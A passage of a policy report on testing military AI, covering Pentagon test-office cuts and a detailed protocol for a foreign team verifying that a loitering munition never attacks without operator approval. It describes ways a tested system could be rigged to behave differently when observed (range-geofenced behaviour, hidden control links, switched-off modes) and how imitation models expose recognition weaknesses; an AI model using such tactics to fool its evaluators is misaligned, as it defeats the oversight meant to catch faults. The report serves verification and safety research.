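| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office, including other units | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The fall in posts overstates the loss of people, since only 82 civilians worked at the office before the order. But the office also lost its contractors and closed its directorate for emerging technologies. IDA had managed the office's test data, and staff told GAO that they lost access to it for about two months, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

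The number of weapons programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancelled projects. The fast-track route for acquiring new weapons is a bigger worry for AI, because it suits software that changes quickly. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026, and its staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law. GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

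DOT&E still published critical findings. In fiscal 2025 it judged the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, about the same proportions as in the previous nine years. It rated only four of 11 systems (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over those nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show a trend, but the ratings do show that the office doesn't pass every system. Foreign readers could reasonably take such a report as better evidence of honest testing than a successful demonstration would be.

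That evidence then became harder to get. According to the lawmakers' letter, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. The lawmakers noted that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and asked the department to restore the reports. Taking them down saved almost no money and removed one of the cheapest forms of access a host can offer.

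Other weaknesses predate the cuts or go beyond DOT&E. GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon test policies often omitted good practices such as involving testers early. The lawmakers wrote that the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026. DOT&E asked for more realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems, places to test several uncrewed systems together, and staff who understand software integration and data analysis.

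### What Congress proposed in 2026

The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed in June 2026 would give American testers more work. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and add criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. DOT&E would have to ensure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

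Two provisions would also help with foreign access, although the committee did not write them for that purpose. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which visitors need most and can't collect themselves. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A military with such a record could show a foreign team how it had handled a particular fault without having to search for the documents first.

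The bill would rely heavily on a shrunken DOT&E. The Pentagon's budget request for that year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, even though the law already required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. If Congress passed these rules and the cut went through, fewer people would be available to check whether the military met the stricter requirements.

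### Testing elsewhere

According to Goussac and Boulanin, a new British Defence Ministry directive on dependable AI covers all defence projects that include AI, and senior officers in each command are responsible for applying it. In November 2025 the ministry began a trial of the AI Model Arena, a platform developed with the British company Advai to compare models on military benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A common platform makes it harder for suppliers to choose tests that favour their own models. But the benchmarks measure only the model, and results may differ in a trial where soldiers use it.

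Ukraine has put speed first because it is fighting for survival. Brave1, a state programme founded in 2023, lets military units buy directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly need a legal and ethical review first, but few details about it are public. In 2024 the digital ministry said it did not intend to propose rules for AI in defence. Ukrainian units learn quickly in combat whether a drone hits its targets, but they are less likely to learn how it would behave near a crowded city or a neutral border, which a neighbour in peacetime would want to know.

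China is much harder to assess. It declared in 2017 that it would speed up the use of AI and related technologies across its forces, and Chinese experts helped write the 22 practices. But there is no public Chinese equivalent of GAO's staffing figures or DOT&E's failure rates. Although this gap doesn't show that China tests badly, a foreign team would arrive with little idea of what normal Chinese testing looks like and would have trouble telling a routine trial from one staged for observers.

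Many countries have no large test range, and some buy their drones abroad and depend on the manufacturer's results. They could test at another country's range. DOT&E's International Test and Evaluation Program supports agreements under which the United States and other countries use each other's ranges and resources. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, also has affiliated test centres in many member countries. Several small states could go further and run a centre together. Its staff would see each member's systems fail as well as succeed, so outside observation would be routine. Rivals would be unlikely to join, but they might trust the centre's reports more than a single ministry's.

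### Would better testing arm a rival?

One serious objection is that cooperation on testing could strengthen rivals. When testers fix a drone that crashes in rain, they make it safer for bystanders but also more dangerous to the enemy.

The usual reply is that unreliable weapons endanger everyone. An autonomous drone that mistakes an airliner for a bomber could start a crisis neither side wanted, and if a whole force runs the same software, one fault could cause many such mistakes at once. Whether this danger outweighs the objection depends on how likely accidents are compared with war, and how likely an accident is to lead to war.

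Suppose help with testing would cut the yearly chance of an accidental clash from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that the rival has a 1% yearly chance of starting a war on purpose, and that the better weapons resulting from the help would make that war 10% more destructive. On average, the help then prevents one clash per century and adds a tenth of a war's damage per century. It is worth giving if an average clash does more than a tenth as much harm as the war, for instance because more than one clash in ten escalates into such a war.

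A small change in the assumptions makes the help much harder to justify. If reliable weapons also tempted the rival to attack, raising the chance of a deliberate war from 1% to 1.2%, the help would be justified only if an average clash did at least about a third as much harm as the war. Nobody knows the true figures, but the calculation suggests that help makes most sense between states that fear an accident more than an attack, and least sense when one of them is looking for an opportunity to attack.

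States can also share advice that mainly prevents accidents, such as how to check that a drone obeys a stop command, stays inside its boundary or recognises a civilian airliner. They can withhold material that mainly helps in combat, such as jamming signals, models of enemy radars and images of camouflaged tanks. The two categories overlap somewhat, since a drone that is better at recognising airliners may also be better at recognising bombers. General guidance such as the 22 practices is already public, and it probably helps a competent rival very little.

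Experienced visitors to a test may notice a fault that the host has missed, such as a drone that ignores its stop command when someone jams its satellite navigation. Reporting the fault would let the host repair its weapon, while keeping quiet would leave a dangerous drone in service but might give the visitors' side an advantage in a war. The two sides should agree before the visit on what visitors must report. A reasonable rule would require them to report any fault that could cause an unintended attack but let them keep other weaknesses to themselves.

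## Running a visit to a test range and reading its results

Before anyone travels, hosts and visitors need to settle other terms besides a duty to report dangerous faults. Suppose a state has a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The state claims that the munition never attacks without an operator's authorisation, even when an enemy jams the radio link. A neighbour doubts this, and the state agrees to host a visiting team at its test range for a week.

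The neighbour's doubt is reasonable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that works where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can also carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. Two munitions with the same abilities can therefore be used under very different rules.

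### Writing the claim and the pass criteria

The host's claim doesn't cover a case in which an operator approves a target and jamming cuts the link while the munition is already diving. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing the link, according to Just Security. One side might call that an authorised attack, while the other might object that the operator could no longer stop it. In 2012 the Pentagon adopted a rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from choosing new targets if communications failed, but did not stop them from attacking a target that an operator had already selected.

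Suppose the two sides settle on this wording:

> The munition attacks only a target that its operator has approved. If the radio link fails before the approval arrives, the munition does not attack. If the link fails afterwards, the munition may finish that attack but may not switch to another target.

They also need to agree in writing on what counts as a pass:

- An attack begins when the munition leaves its circling height in a dive or arms its fuse, whichever happens first.
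- The visitors will watch 20 runs without a valid approval. One attack in any of them disproves the claim.
- A run counts only if the munition detected a target and had time to attack it.
- The host may cancel a run only for listed reasons, such as lightning or engine failure, and must then repeat it.

Without the third rule, the host could pass a run by flying the munition over an empty field. Fixing the number of runs keeps both sides from testing until they get the result they want. A host could still undermine this step by insisting on vague wording, such as a promise that holds "in normal operation". Visitors can expose this by asking the host to name a result that would count as a failure.

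### Declaring the configuration and choosing the team

The host then declares exactly what it will fly: the airframe, the radio, the software in the munition and control station, the model weights and all the settings. The declaration should list every mode the munition has, including any the host says it never uses. A well-run military should have this list already. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023), for instance, generally requires senior officials to approve a weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes before formal development and again before fielding.

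At the start and end of the week, the host computes a digital fingerprint of each file, like the short codes that Altmann proposed for combat recordings. If technicians install an update on Wednesday, the fingerprints won't match, and the count of clean runs should normally restart at zero. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, recommend clear rules on which changes require which tests, so correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen need not void three days of the visitors' work. However, the host can make a computer it controls display any fingerprint. Checking whether the declared munition matches those in service is a separate problem.

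For this claim, the team needs a radio engineer who understands jamming, someone who has operated loitering munitions, a machine-learning engineer, a statistician, a range safety officer and an interpreter. A team of diplomats and generals would probably learn little from the visit.

The Treaty on Open Skies, which lets member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, offers a model for choosing the team and for several later steps. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, after nearly two decades of flights. Under the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, each state circulates a list of up to 400 people who may take part, and the other members have 30 days to reject names. Visas for accepted people must be valid for at least two years. A list like this makes it harder for a host to block an inconvenient expert at the last minute. If the host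 rejects three radio engineers in a row, the visitors should ask why. The host can also use the list to check whether the visitors have filled the team with intelligence officers.

### Choosing scenarios that the host cannot rehearse

The host could design half of the 20 runs, since it knows what the munition is for, and the visitors could design the other half. They should keep some of theirs secret until the morning of the test. They might:

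- jam the link in short bursts, so that fragments of messages get through;
- have the operator approve a tank, then hide the tank behind smoke and drive a truck into view;
- have the operator withdraw approval one second before the jamming starts;
- restore the link after a long silence, to see whether the control station resends an old approval.

The U.S. Department of Defense requires its autonomous weapons to work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The visitor at the jammer should apply the same standard and behave like an enemy who wants the munition to misfire. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) similarly recommends that specialised red teams design scenarios that might fool a system into breaking the law of war, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a kind that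 both civilians and irregular fighters drive. The advice is sound, though Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and so has a commercial interest in more testing.

Keeping scenarios secret conflicts with safety review, because the host's safety officers can't approve a run they know nothing about. The Open Skies Treaty handles a similar conflict by setting deadlines. The visitors submit their flight plan only after they arrive, and the host has four hours to accept it or propose changes, which may not put any point of its territory off limits. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the visitors can go home without using up one of their permitted flights.

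But the treaty requires the visitors to submit the plan at least 24 hours before take-off. On a test range, that much notice would give a dishonest host time to load different settings into a munition. It is better for the safety officers to approve limits in advance than to approve each run. For example, they could let the visitors park any of six vehicles anywhere inside a marked square and start the jamming at any moment.

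A host can rig its own half of the scenarios by choosing backgrounds against which the munition detects almost nothing. The log will then show no detections, and the runs won't count. Visitors can also be unfair, for instance by demanding a flight in heavy snow when the host never claimed that the munition works in snow. Such a run may be interesting, but it belongs in a separate tally.

### Keeping the range safe

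This test creates the situation that worries the neighbour, in which a munition is above a target and has no working radio link. The host should replace the explosive with an inert weight, clear the area and fit a separate receiver that lets a safety officer end the flight. The visitors' jammer must not transmit on that receiver's frequency.

A dishonest host could also use the receiver to cheat, by having an officer end the flight whenever the munition was about to attack and blame a gust of wind. The visitors should therefore record signals on the receiver's frequency and count any flight ended after the dive has begun as an attack. If the officer ends the flight earlier, the host repeats the run, but the report should still mention the cancelled one. Suppose the host needs 25 launches to complete 20 runs, and none of the 20 ends in an attack. If all five cancelled runs would have, the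 true failure rate was 20%, so the report should give the number of launches as well as the number of completed runs.

A host can also use safety as an excuse to refuse difficult scenarios. Under Open Skies, a host whose visitors want to fly through hazardous airspace must specify the hazard, then either coordinate or suspend the dangerous activity, or propose another altitude, route or time. A test range could follow the same rule. CNAS has urged the Pentagon to adapt its test safety policies to uncrewed systems, because these systems pose a different risk to human life than crewed aircraft do. A range that applies its fighter-jet rules to a small drone may cancel many runs unnecessarily.

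### Instruments, clocks and logs

Equipment lists in arms control can be very detailed. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed each American inspection team five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones. Visitors to the munition test would need cameras, a tracking radar, a recorder for radio signals and an accurate clock.

Both sides have to trust the instruments, whoever owns them. Open Skies members can take part in certifying each other's sensors. The host provides a calibration target near the airfield, and either side can ask the aircraft to fly over it to confirm what the sensors can detect. If a member later suspects that a sensor no longer matches the certified one, it can request a demonstration flight. Visitors to a range could check the host's radar similarly, by flying their own small drone along a known path.

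Synchronised clocks matter because the claim depends on the order of events. Suppose the control station's clock is two seconds behind. If the operator sends an approval one second after the munition starts its dive, the log will show the approval one second before the dive, and an unauthorised attack will look like an authorised one. To catch this, the two sides can begin every run with a flash of light and a radio pulse, then check that every recorder registered them at the same time.

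The agreed log should record the state of the radio link and the fuse, as well as the software's target scores and the operator's commands. The U.S. Department of Defense wants the controls of such weapons to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. A recording of the operator's screen is therefore useful too. If the munition attacks after the operator presses a button marked "track", the host may call this an authorisation, and the recording will show visitors how the button was labelled.

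Davidovic and Regan also describe "shadow testing", in which a system makes decisions but cannot act on them. The host could fly the munition with its attack function disconnected while the log records every moment at which it would have dived. This is cheap enough to repeat dozens of times. The visitors would have to rely on the host's log, though, so they should repeat some of the scenarios with the attack function connected and check whether the munition dives when the log recorded that it would have. The limits that protect the host's secrets determine how much of the log the visitors may see.

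### Watching the runs

During each run, one visitor sits with the operator, another works the jammer and a third watches the tracking display. The host should use an ordinary crew. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* treats operators' ability to supervise a system under operational conditions as a key part of testing.

The simplest way to cheat would be to fly a munition that cannot attack at all, so the team adds ten runs in which the operator approves the target. The visitors shuffle 30 cards, and just before the munition reaches its target, the operator opens the next card to learn whether to approve. If the munition dives on all ten approved runs and on none of the others, it can clearly attack, and its attacks probably depend on the approval. Nobody else on the host's side should see the card, since a technician who knew its contents could stop the munition from diving on unapproved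 runs.

Even then, the host could restrain the munition through a hidden second link, by satellite or on an undeclared frequency. The visitors' radio recorder might detect this link. More subtly, the host could write software that recognises the test range's coordinates and disables autonomous attacks there. To check for this, the visitors could ask to hold a few runs at sites they choose, or to feed the munition false satellite navigation signals that place it somewhere else. A host may refuse both requests simply because it is worried about safety, but the visitors' report should still mention that this possibility went untested.

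The visitors can also spoil a run. If their jammer transmits outside the agreed frequencies, it could block the safety receiver or make the munition crash. The host should therefore record the radio signals too, so the two sides can compare recordings if a run goes wrong.

### Joint custody and the signed report

It is easier to prevent arguments about tampering than to settle them. Under Open Skies, the aircraft may not transmit its images during the flight. After landing, the crew seals each roll of film in a container in front of both sides. Up to two officials from the other side can then watch the technicians unseal, develop and copy the film. If the cameras produce two originals, the side that did not provide the aircraft chooses which one to take. If the side that provided the aircraft had doctored one original, it would have an even chance of handing over the genuine one, and doctoring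 both under observation would be much harder. Spitzer, a physicist at the University of Hamburg, found that the authenticity of Open Skies images was largely undisputed (Spitzer 2019).

The same procedure works for a munition's log. Two recorders store identical data, the visitors choose one after the munition lands, and both sides immediately compute and sign its digital fingerprint, which would change if anyone later edited the log. The fingerprint can't show that the original log was accurate, so the visitors still need to compare it with their own cameras and radio recordings. The two sides should also agree on what happens if a recorder fails. If the host has to repeat every run that has no log, it has no reason to lose one deliberately.

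Open Skies visitors complete a standard mission report before they leave. It covers the route, the weather and when each sensor was working. Both sides sign it, and all other members receive it within seven days. If a host prohibits a flight, it has to record this immediately and send every member a written explanation within seven days.

A report on the munition should start with the facts both sides can sign: the claim, the declared configuration, every launch including the cancelled ones, and what the munition did. Judgements come afterwards, and anyone who disagrees can attach a dissent. Suppose the visitors' radio engineer saw an unexplained signal during run 14 and the host says it came from a passing lorry. A report limited to what everyone accepted would omit the signal, but an attached dissent lets a reader know to examine the recording of run 14.

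### What twenty clean runs prove

Suppose the munition performs perfectly during the visit, attacking on all ten approved runs and on none of the 20 unapproved runs. The visitors would still want to know how often it might attack without approval.

Engineers call this zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as a well-established technique, which in its simplest form assumes that every run has the same chance of failure. If that chance is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

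upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 clean runs, the bound is about 14%. A munition that attacked without approval on one run in seven would have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 runs without an unapproved attack. If it did so on one run in 20, the chance would be 36%.

| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Days needed at four runs a day |
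|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5 |
| 59 | 5% | 15 |
| 299 | 1% | 75 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 749 |

No host will accept observers for two years to prove one claim about one munition. Even a rate of at most 1% is not very reassuring, because a military that launched 1,000 such munitions under jamming could expect up to ten unauthorised attacks.

If the munition attacks without approval during the visit, the host might make a weaker claim instead, such as fewer than one unauthorised attack per hundred runs. Supporting that claim takes 473 runs with one failure, compared with 299 with none. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also finds that one additional failure significantly increases the number of runs needed. The two sides should decide before the visit how many failures they will tolerate, or the host will be tempted to keep adding runs after each failure.

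The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this munition's failure rate is below 14%. To get that probability, the visitors also have to factor in what they believed before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which deals with self-driving cars, starts with the assessors' prior confidence that the car has reached its safety goal and updates it with the miles driven and the failures observed. None of these calculations helps if the host has switched off a forbidden mode for the week.

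The upper bound also assumes that the runs are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the team runs four scenarios five times each, and the software behaves identically whenever a scenario is repeated. The 20 runs then provide only four separate pieces of evidence, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 53%. Visitors with a limited number of launches should therefore vary the scenarios and repeat few of them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a theorem that testers can use to check how well their confidence holds up if the runs might not be independent.

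The team should keep a separate count for scenarios that the visitors design to trick the munition. These scenarios are the best way to find a violation, but they don't represent everyday use, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the munition fails in service. To estimate that, the team should draw test conditions at random from the list that the host has declared.

### Filling the gap with simulation

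Civilian engineers also need many tests to show that a failure rate is low. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* mentions the safety protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose assessors used a target of one failure per 10,000 demands. Showing with 99% confidence that a system meets this target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests (about 46,000 by the formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05). Testers usually run that many in a simulated environment.

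The host would run the munition's real software on a computer that feeds it artificial video, radio signals and flight data. With enough computers, 2,995 runs could finish overnight. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* asks testers to state when and how much they will rely on simulation and how they will validate it, especially where an enemy is likely to deceive the system.

Visitors can check the simulation by asking for predictions before the live runs. Each evening they give the host the next day's conditions for a few of the runs, and the host seals the simulation's forecasts in an envelope. The forecasts need to include whether the munition will attack, how far away it will detect the truck, and how many seconds after losing the link it will turn back. The last two are much harder to predict than the first, since a worthless simulation that always produced "no attack" would agree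 with all 20 clean runs.

Suppose the simulation gives a range for the turn-back time that should contain the true value in 95% of runs. In 12 live runs, the visitors should expect perhaps one result outside its range. If the simulation were accurate, three or more misses would happen only about 2% of the time, so three misses would be a good reason to distrust its 2,995 clean runs. The host could also cheat by widening the ranges until they contained almost any result, but the visitors would notice this when they opened the envelopes, because a range like "between one and 90 seconds" is too wide to be useful.

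As another check, the host deliberately adds a known fault to the munition's software, such as an approval that never expires, and runs the faulty version in the simulation and on the range. If the munition attacks an unapproved truck on the range but behaves correctly in the simulation, the simulation can't detect the kind of failure the visitors are looking for.

Even a simulation that passes these checks can leave out something important, such as a type of jamming its programmers had never encountered. If the visitors think there is a one-in-20 chance that an omission is hiding a fault, they can reduce that chance only with different live runs or a better simulation, not with another million runs of the same one. Davidovic and Regan consider simulated data often inadequate for high-risk weapons and want tests in actual conditions, followed by gradual deployment. In the study of self-driving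 cars, failure-free simulation strengthens the assessors' prior confidence, which road tests then check. The same approach would suit a test range.

### Failure outside the tested conditions

These figures apply only to the conditions the team sampled, and a system that does well in those conditions can fail in others. Defense One reported in December 2021 that, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program had performed well with images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. Testers then gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right only about 25% of the time, although it was 90% confident in its answers. Simpson blamed the training data.

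That program is old, and newer ones may handle a change of angle better. But the visitors could not have predicted the failure from any number of earlier successful runs, and the program's reported confidence would have misled them.

Software that only gives advice can be just as sensitive to its inputs. Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies gave prominent language models a set of national security scenarios. Callahan reports that the models were more likely to recommend escalation for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India. If a host tests such a program only with its own country's name in the scenarios, the results may not hold for its neighbours. Visitors can easily check for this by swapping the country names and rerunning the scenario.

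For the loitering munition, the honest way to present the 20 clean runs is to break them down by condition:

| Condition (no valid approval in any run) | Clean runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link working | 4 | 53% |
| Continuous jamming | 8 | 31% |
| Jamming in short bursts | 4 | 53% |
| Approval withdrawn just before jamming | 4 | 53% |
| All runs together | 20 | 14% |

The 14% bound is valid only if the munition meets these conditions in roughly the same proportions in service as in the test. If an enemy learns that short bursts confuse it, most of the jamming will come in short bursts, and the relevant bound becomes 53%. The visitors could use more of their launches to test the condition that worries them most. Using all 20 for short bursts would have lowered that bound to 14%, but they would have learned nothing about the other three conditions.

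The table should also list the conditions nobody tested. The team flew the munition by day, in dry weather, over open ground, against vehicles from the host's own army. The team did not test it at night, over a town, or with several munitions in the air at once, so the host cannot cite the visit as evidence that the munition will wait for an order in those conditions.

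## Protecting military secrets during a visit

During a week at the range, the visitors would learn much more than whether the loitering munition waits for its operator's approval. Their radar would record its speed and how tightly it turns, and their radio recorder would capture the signals it exchanges with the control station. Even a host that keeps its promise about approvals has reason to hide all of this, so the two sides also have to negotiate what the visitors will not see.

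### What the host could lose

A test can easily reveal a weapon's performance limits. If a munition repeatedly detects trucks at 1,800 metres but never at 2,200, the visitors learn how far away to keep a convoy. Recordings of the control link would help their engineers build a better jammer. Crews can also reveal tactics, for instance by always approaching with the sun behind them. Training data can expose how the host gathers intelligence. Visitors who found close-up photographs of their own newest tank among the training images would suspect a spy.

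The conditions in which the AI fails are probably the most damaging secret a visit could reveal, because an enemy can often recreate them. If a munition's software can't recognise a truck with a striped tarpaulin over its bonnet, an enemy who learns this can use tarpaulins to hide its trucks from every munition that runs the same model. By contrast, an enemy who learns where a tank's armour is thin still needs a weapon that can hit that spot, and one who learns a missile's maximum range can only stay beyond it.

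The visitors might even discover weaknesses that did not appear in the tests. With enough recordings of the munition's sensor inputs and responses, their engineers could train a model to imitate it, then try millions of disguises on the imitation. The imitation wouldn't have to be exact, because images that fool one recognition model often fool others trained on similar data.

Software is easier to repair than armour, and a host could start retraining the model as soon as the visitors left. But it would first have to realise what they had noticed, and the results of the visit would no longer apply to the retrained model.

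Strong and weak militaries both have reasons to refuse a visit. A strong one doesn't want rivals to learn how to counter its best weapons, and a weak one may fear that visitors will see how badly its drones work. Harack and colleagues mention that an inspection might expose a state that is bluffing about its power. Since hosts that are keeping their commitments can have good reasons to refuse, a refusal is only weak evidence of cheating.

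### The trade-off between transparency and security

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but an adversary can exploit what it reveals. The Soviet Union raised a similar fear of spying in the 1963 test-ban talks.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on how sensitive the information is. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers that might attack it. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no active programmes for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, so foreign governments that had taken the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons were wrong.

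The trade-off between verification and secrecy also depends on how much a check reveals beyond whether a state is complying. A check that proved compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no trade-off. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because effective inspectors would have had to learn so much about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets.

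The third factor Harack and colleagues give is what other states can find out for themselves. If their spies and satellites have already collected everything a visit could reveal, the host has nothing left to protect.

Drones do badly on the first two factors. *The GPT Dilemma* cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that inspections are more likely to reveal military vulnerabilities when a technology is widely built into both civilian and military systems, as drones are. The third factor suggests that a host would lose least on a first visit by showing a munition it has already used in a war, because its rivals have probably collected the wreckage. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The same applies to tests, because a visit to a range with no other secret projects needs fewer restrictions.

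### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has some of the most detailed rules on what a host may hide. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to the convention only after spending decades solving the problem of verification. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on the other's territory, and the other has no right to refuse.

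Managed access helped make this acceptable. The convention's Verification Annex lets the host negotiate how far inspectors may go inside the site. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or traces of them. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

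In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This duty would be valuable on a test range, because a host that refused to fly the munition at a site of the visitors' choice would have to show in some other way that the munition doesn't behave differently at its home range. For example, the host could offer a few flights with the satellite navigation receiver disconnected.

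The timetable for inspecting suspected chemical weapons sites would work less well for AI. A host can keep inspectors out of the suspected area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, and the inspection itself lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides extend it. The delay matters less for chemical weapons because residues can survive days of scrubbing and inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site while they wait. But a technician can delete a forbidden software mode in seconds, and vehicle checks would not detect it.

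Nobody knows how well these rules would work against a host with something to hide, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, and states have only rehearsed them. But inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared chemical plants, where companies protect trade secrets in similar ways. The closest real example of managed access at suspect sites comes from the visits to Russian biological facilities, where the hosts used the limits on access to obstruct the visitors.

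### Covers, stand-ins and yes-or-no instruments

Shrouding hides very little that visitors need if their question is about behaviour. They don't need to see the camera up close to learn whether the munition dives without approval. But a cover big enough to hide the camera could also hide the receiver for a secret second radio link. If the claim is about what is wired to the trigger, visitors can't verify it while the wiring is covered.

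Surrogate targets hide which real vehicles the software can recognise. The host could train the software to recognise an invented vehicle, such as a van with a plywood turret, and use only those vans in the test. Britain and Norway did something similar in 2009, when they rehearsed a nuclear warhead inspection using a radioactive cobalt source in place of the real material. A surrogate works well for testing a claim about approvals, as long as the munition attacks it on the approved runs. It is nearly useless for testing a claim about performance, because finding nine in ten of the vans doesn't show that the munition can find a tank under a camouflage net.

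A yes-or-no instrument takes a secret measurement and displays only whether the result meets an agreed standard. Britain and Norway built a prototype that measures a warhead's radiation and shows inspectors a green or red light. Chemical inspectors can set their analysis equipment to report only chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. On a test range, a sealed computer could read the munition's full log, check whether a valid approval came before every attack, and show a green or red light. The visitors would never see the camera images or target scores.

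The host worries that such a box will leak data, and the visitors worry that it will always show green. The two sides can design it together and build several copies. The visitors pick one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle, while the host keeps the one that has processed the secret log. The visitors should also feed the box a few logs that contain a violation, to check that it turns red.

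Even yes-or-no answers leak information if the visitors can ask enough questions. If they know that the munition detects trucks somewhere between zero and eight kilometres away, they can ask whether it detects them at four, then at two or six, and halve the remaining range each time. After ten answers they would know the distance to within:

8,000 metres ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 8 metres

The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance, but then the visitors can't follow up on anything unexpected. For example, the British visitor at Obolensk would not have found the explosion marks in the dark room by keeping to agreed questions.

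Harack and colleagues' proposal for data centres could protect both sides' secrets when the software being tested gives advice. States would build a data centre that each has verified, where computers could process secret material without exposing it. The host would load its model, the visitors would load their secret test questions, and only an agreed score would come out. This would need several years of serious work and investment. The data centre could test a drone's software in simulation but couldn't replace a test flight.

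### Neutral teams and delayed or summary data

A host could admit engineers from a neutral country or institute instead of officers from a rival. The engineers could examine the full log and tell the rival only whether the munition passed. This protects far more than covers do, but the rival has to trust the engineers' skill and honesty. The host still takes some risk, because neutral countries also have intelligence services and drone companies.

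Delaying the release of test data helps only if the secret goes out of date before the claim does. Radio frequencies may change within months, whereas a camera may stay in service for 20 years. Detailed logs released after two years would do little harm if the host had replaced its software by then, but they would show little about the new version. They could still deter lying if the visitors had recorded the logs' digital fingerprint on the day of the test.

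Summary data can leave out what the visitors need to know. If a munition recognises the right vehicle in 36 of 40 runs, its success rate is 90%. But if five runs took place in fog and all four failures were among them, its success rate in fog is only 20%. The host doesn't want an enemy to learn that the munition performs badly in fog. As a compromise, the host could report the munition's lowest success rate in any condition without naming the condition, and let a neutral team confirm the figure.

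For the week with the loitering munition, the host could protect many of its secrets without much loss to the visitors.

| What the host wants to hide | How it could hide it | What the visitors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | Begin every run with the truck well within range | Nothing that this claim depends on |
| Signals on the control link | Fit a training radio that uses other frequencies | Some confidence that the munition would behave the same with its wartime radio |
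| Vehicles the software recognises | Use stand-in vehicles | Evidence about real targets |
| Camera images and target scores | Let only a sealed computer read them | The chance to notice an odd pattern |
| Crew tactics | Prescribe the route and height of each approach | Evidence of how crews supervise the munition when they fly it their own way |

The munition's reaction to jamming is much harder to hide, because the visitors came to test it. Even an honest host with no unauthorised attacks to conceal might want to hide that jamming makes the munition turn back early or circle until its battery runs out, since this would be useful to an enemy. A sealed computer could report only the number of valid runs and the number of unauthorised attacks, but the visitors would still see, for example, the munition fly home after three seconds of jamming. To hide that too, the host would need a neutral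 team to operate the jammer and the radar, using the visitors' list of jamming patterns. The visitors would then depend entirely on that team.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In autumn 2026 two American AI companies gave outsiders access to systems whose details they wanted to keep secret. One of them, Anthropic, announced on 15 October that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish evidence and their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories, but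 it also decides whether material falls within them.

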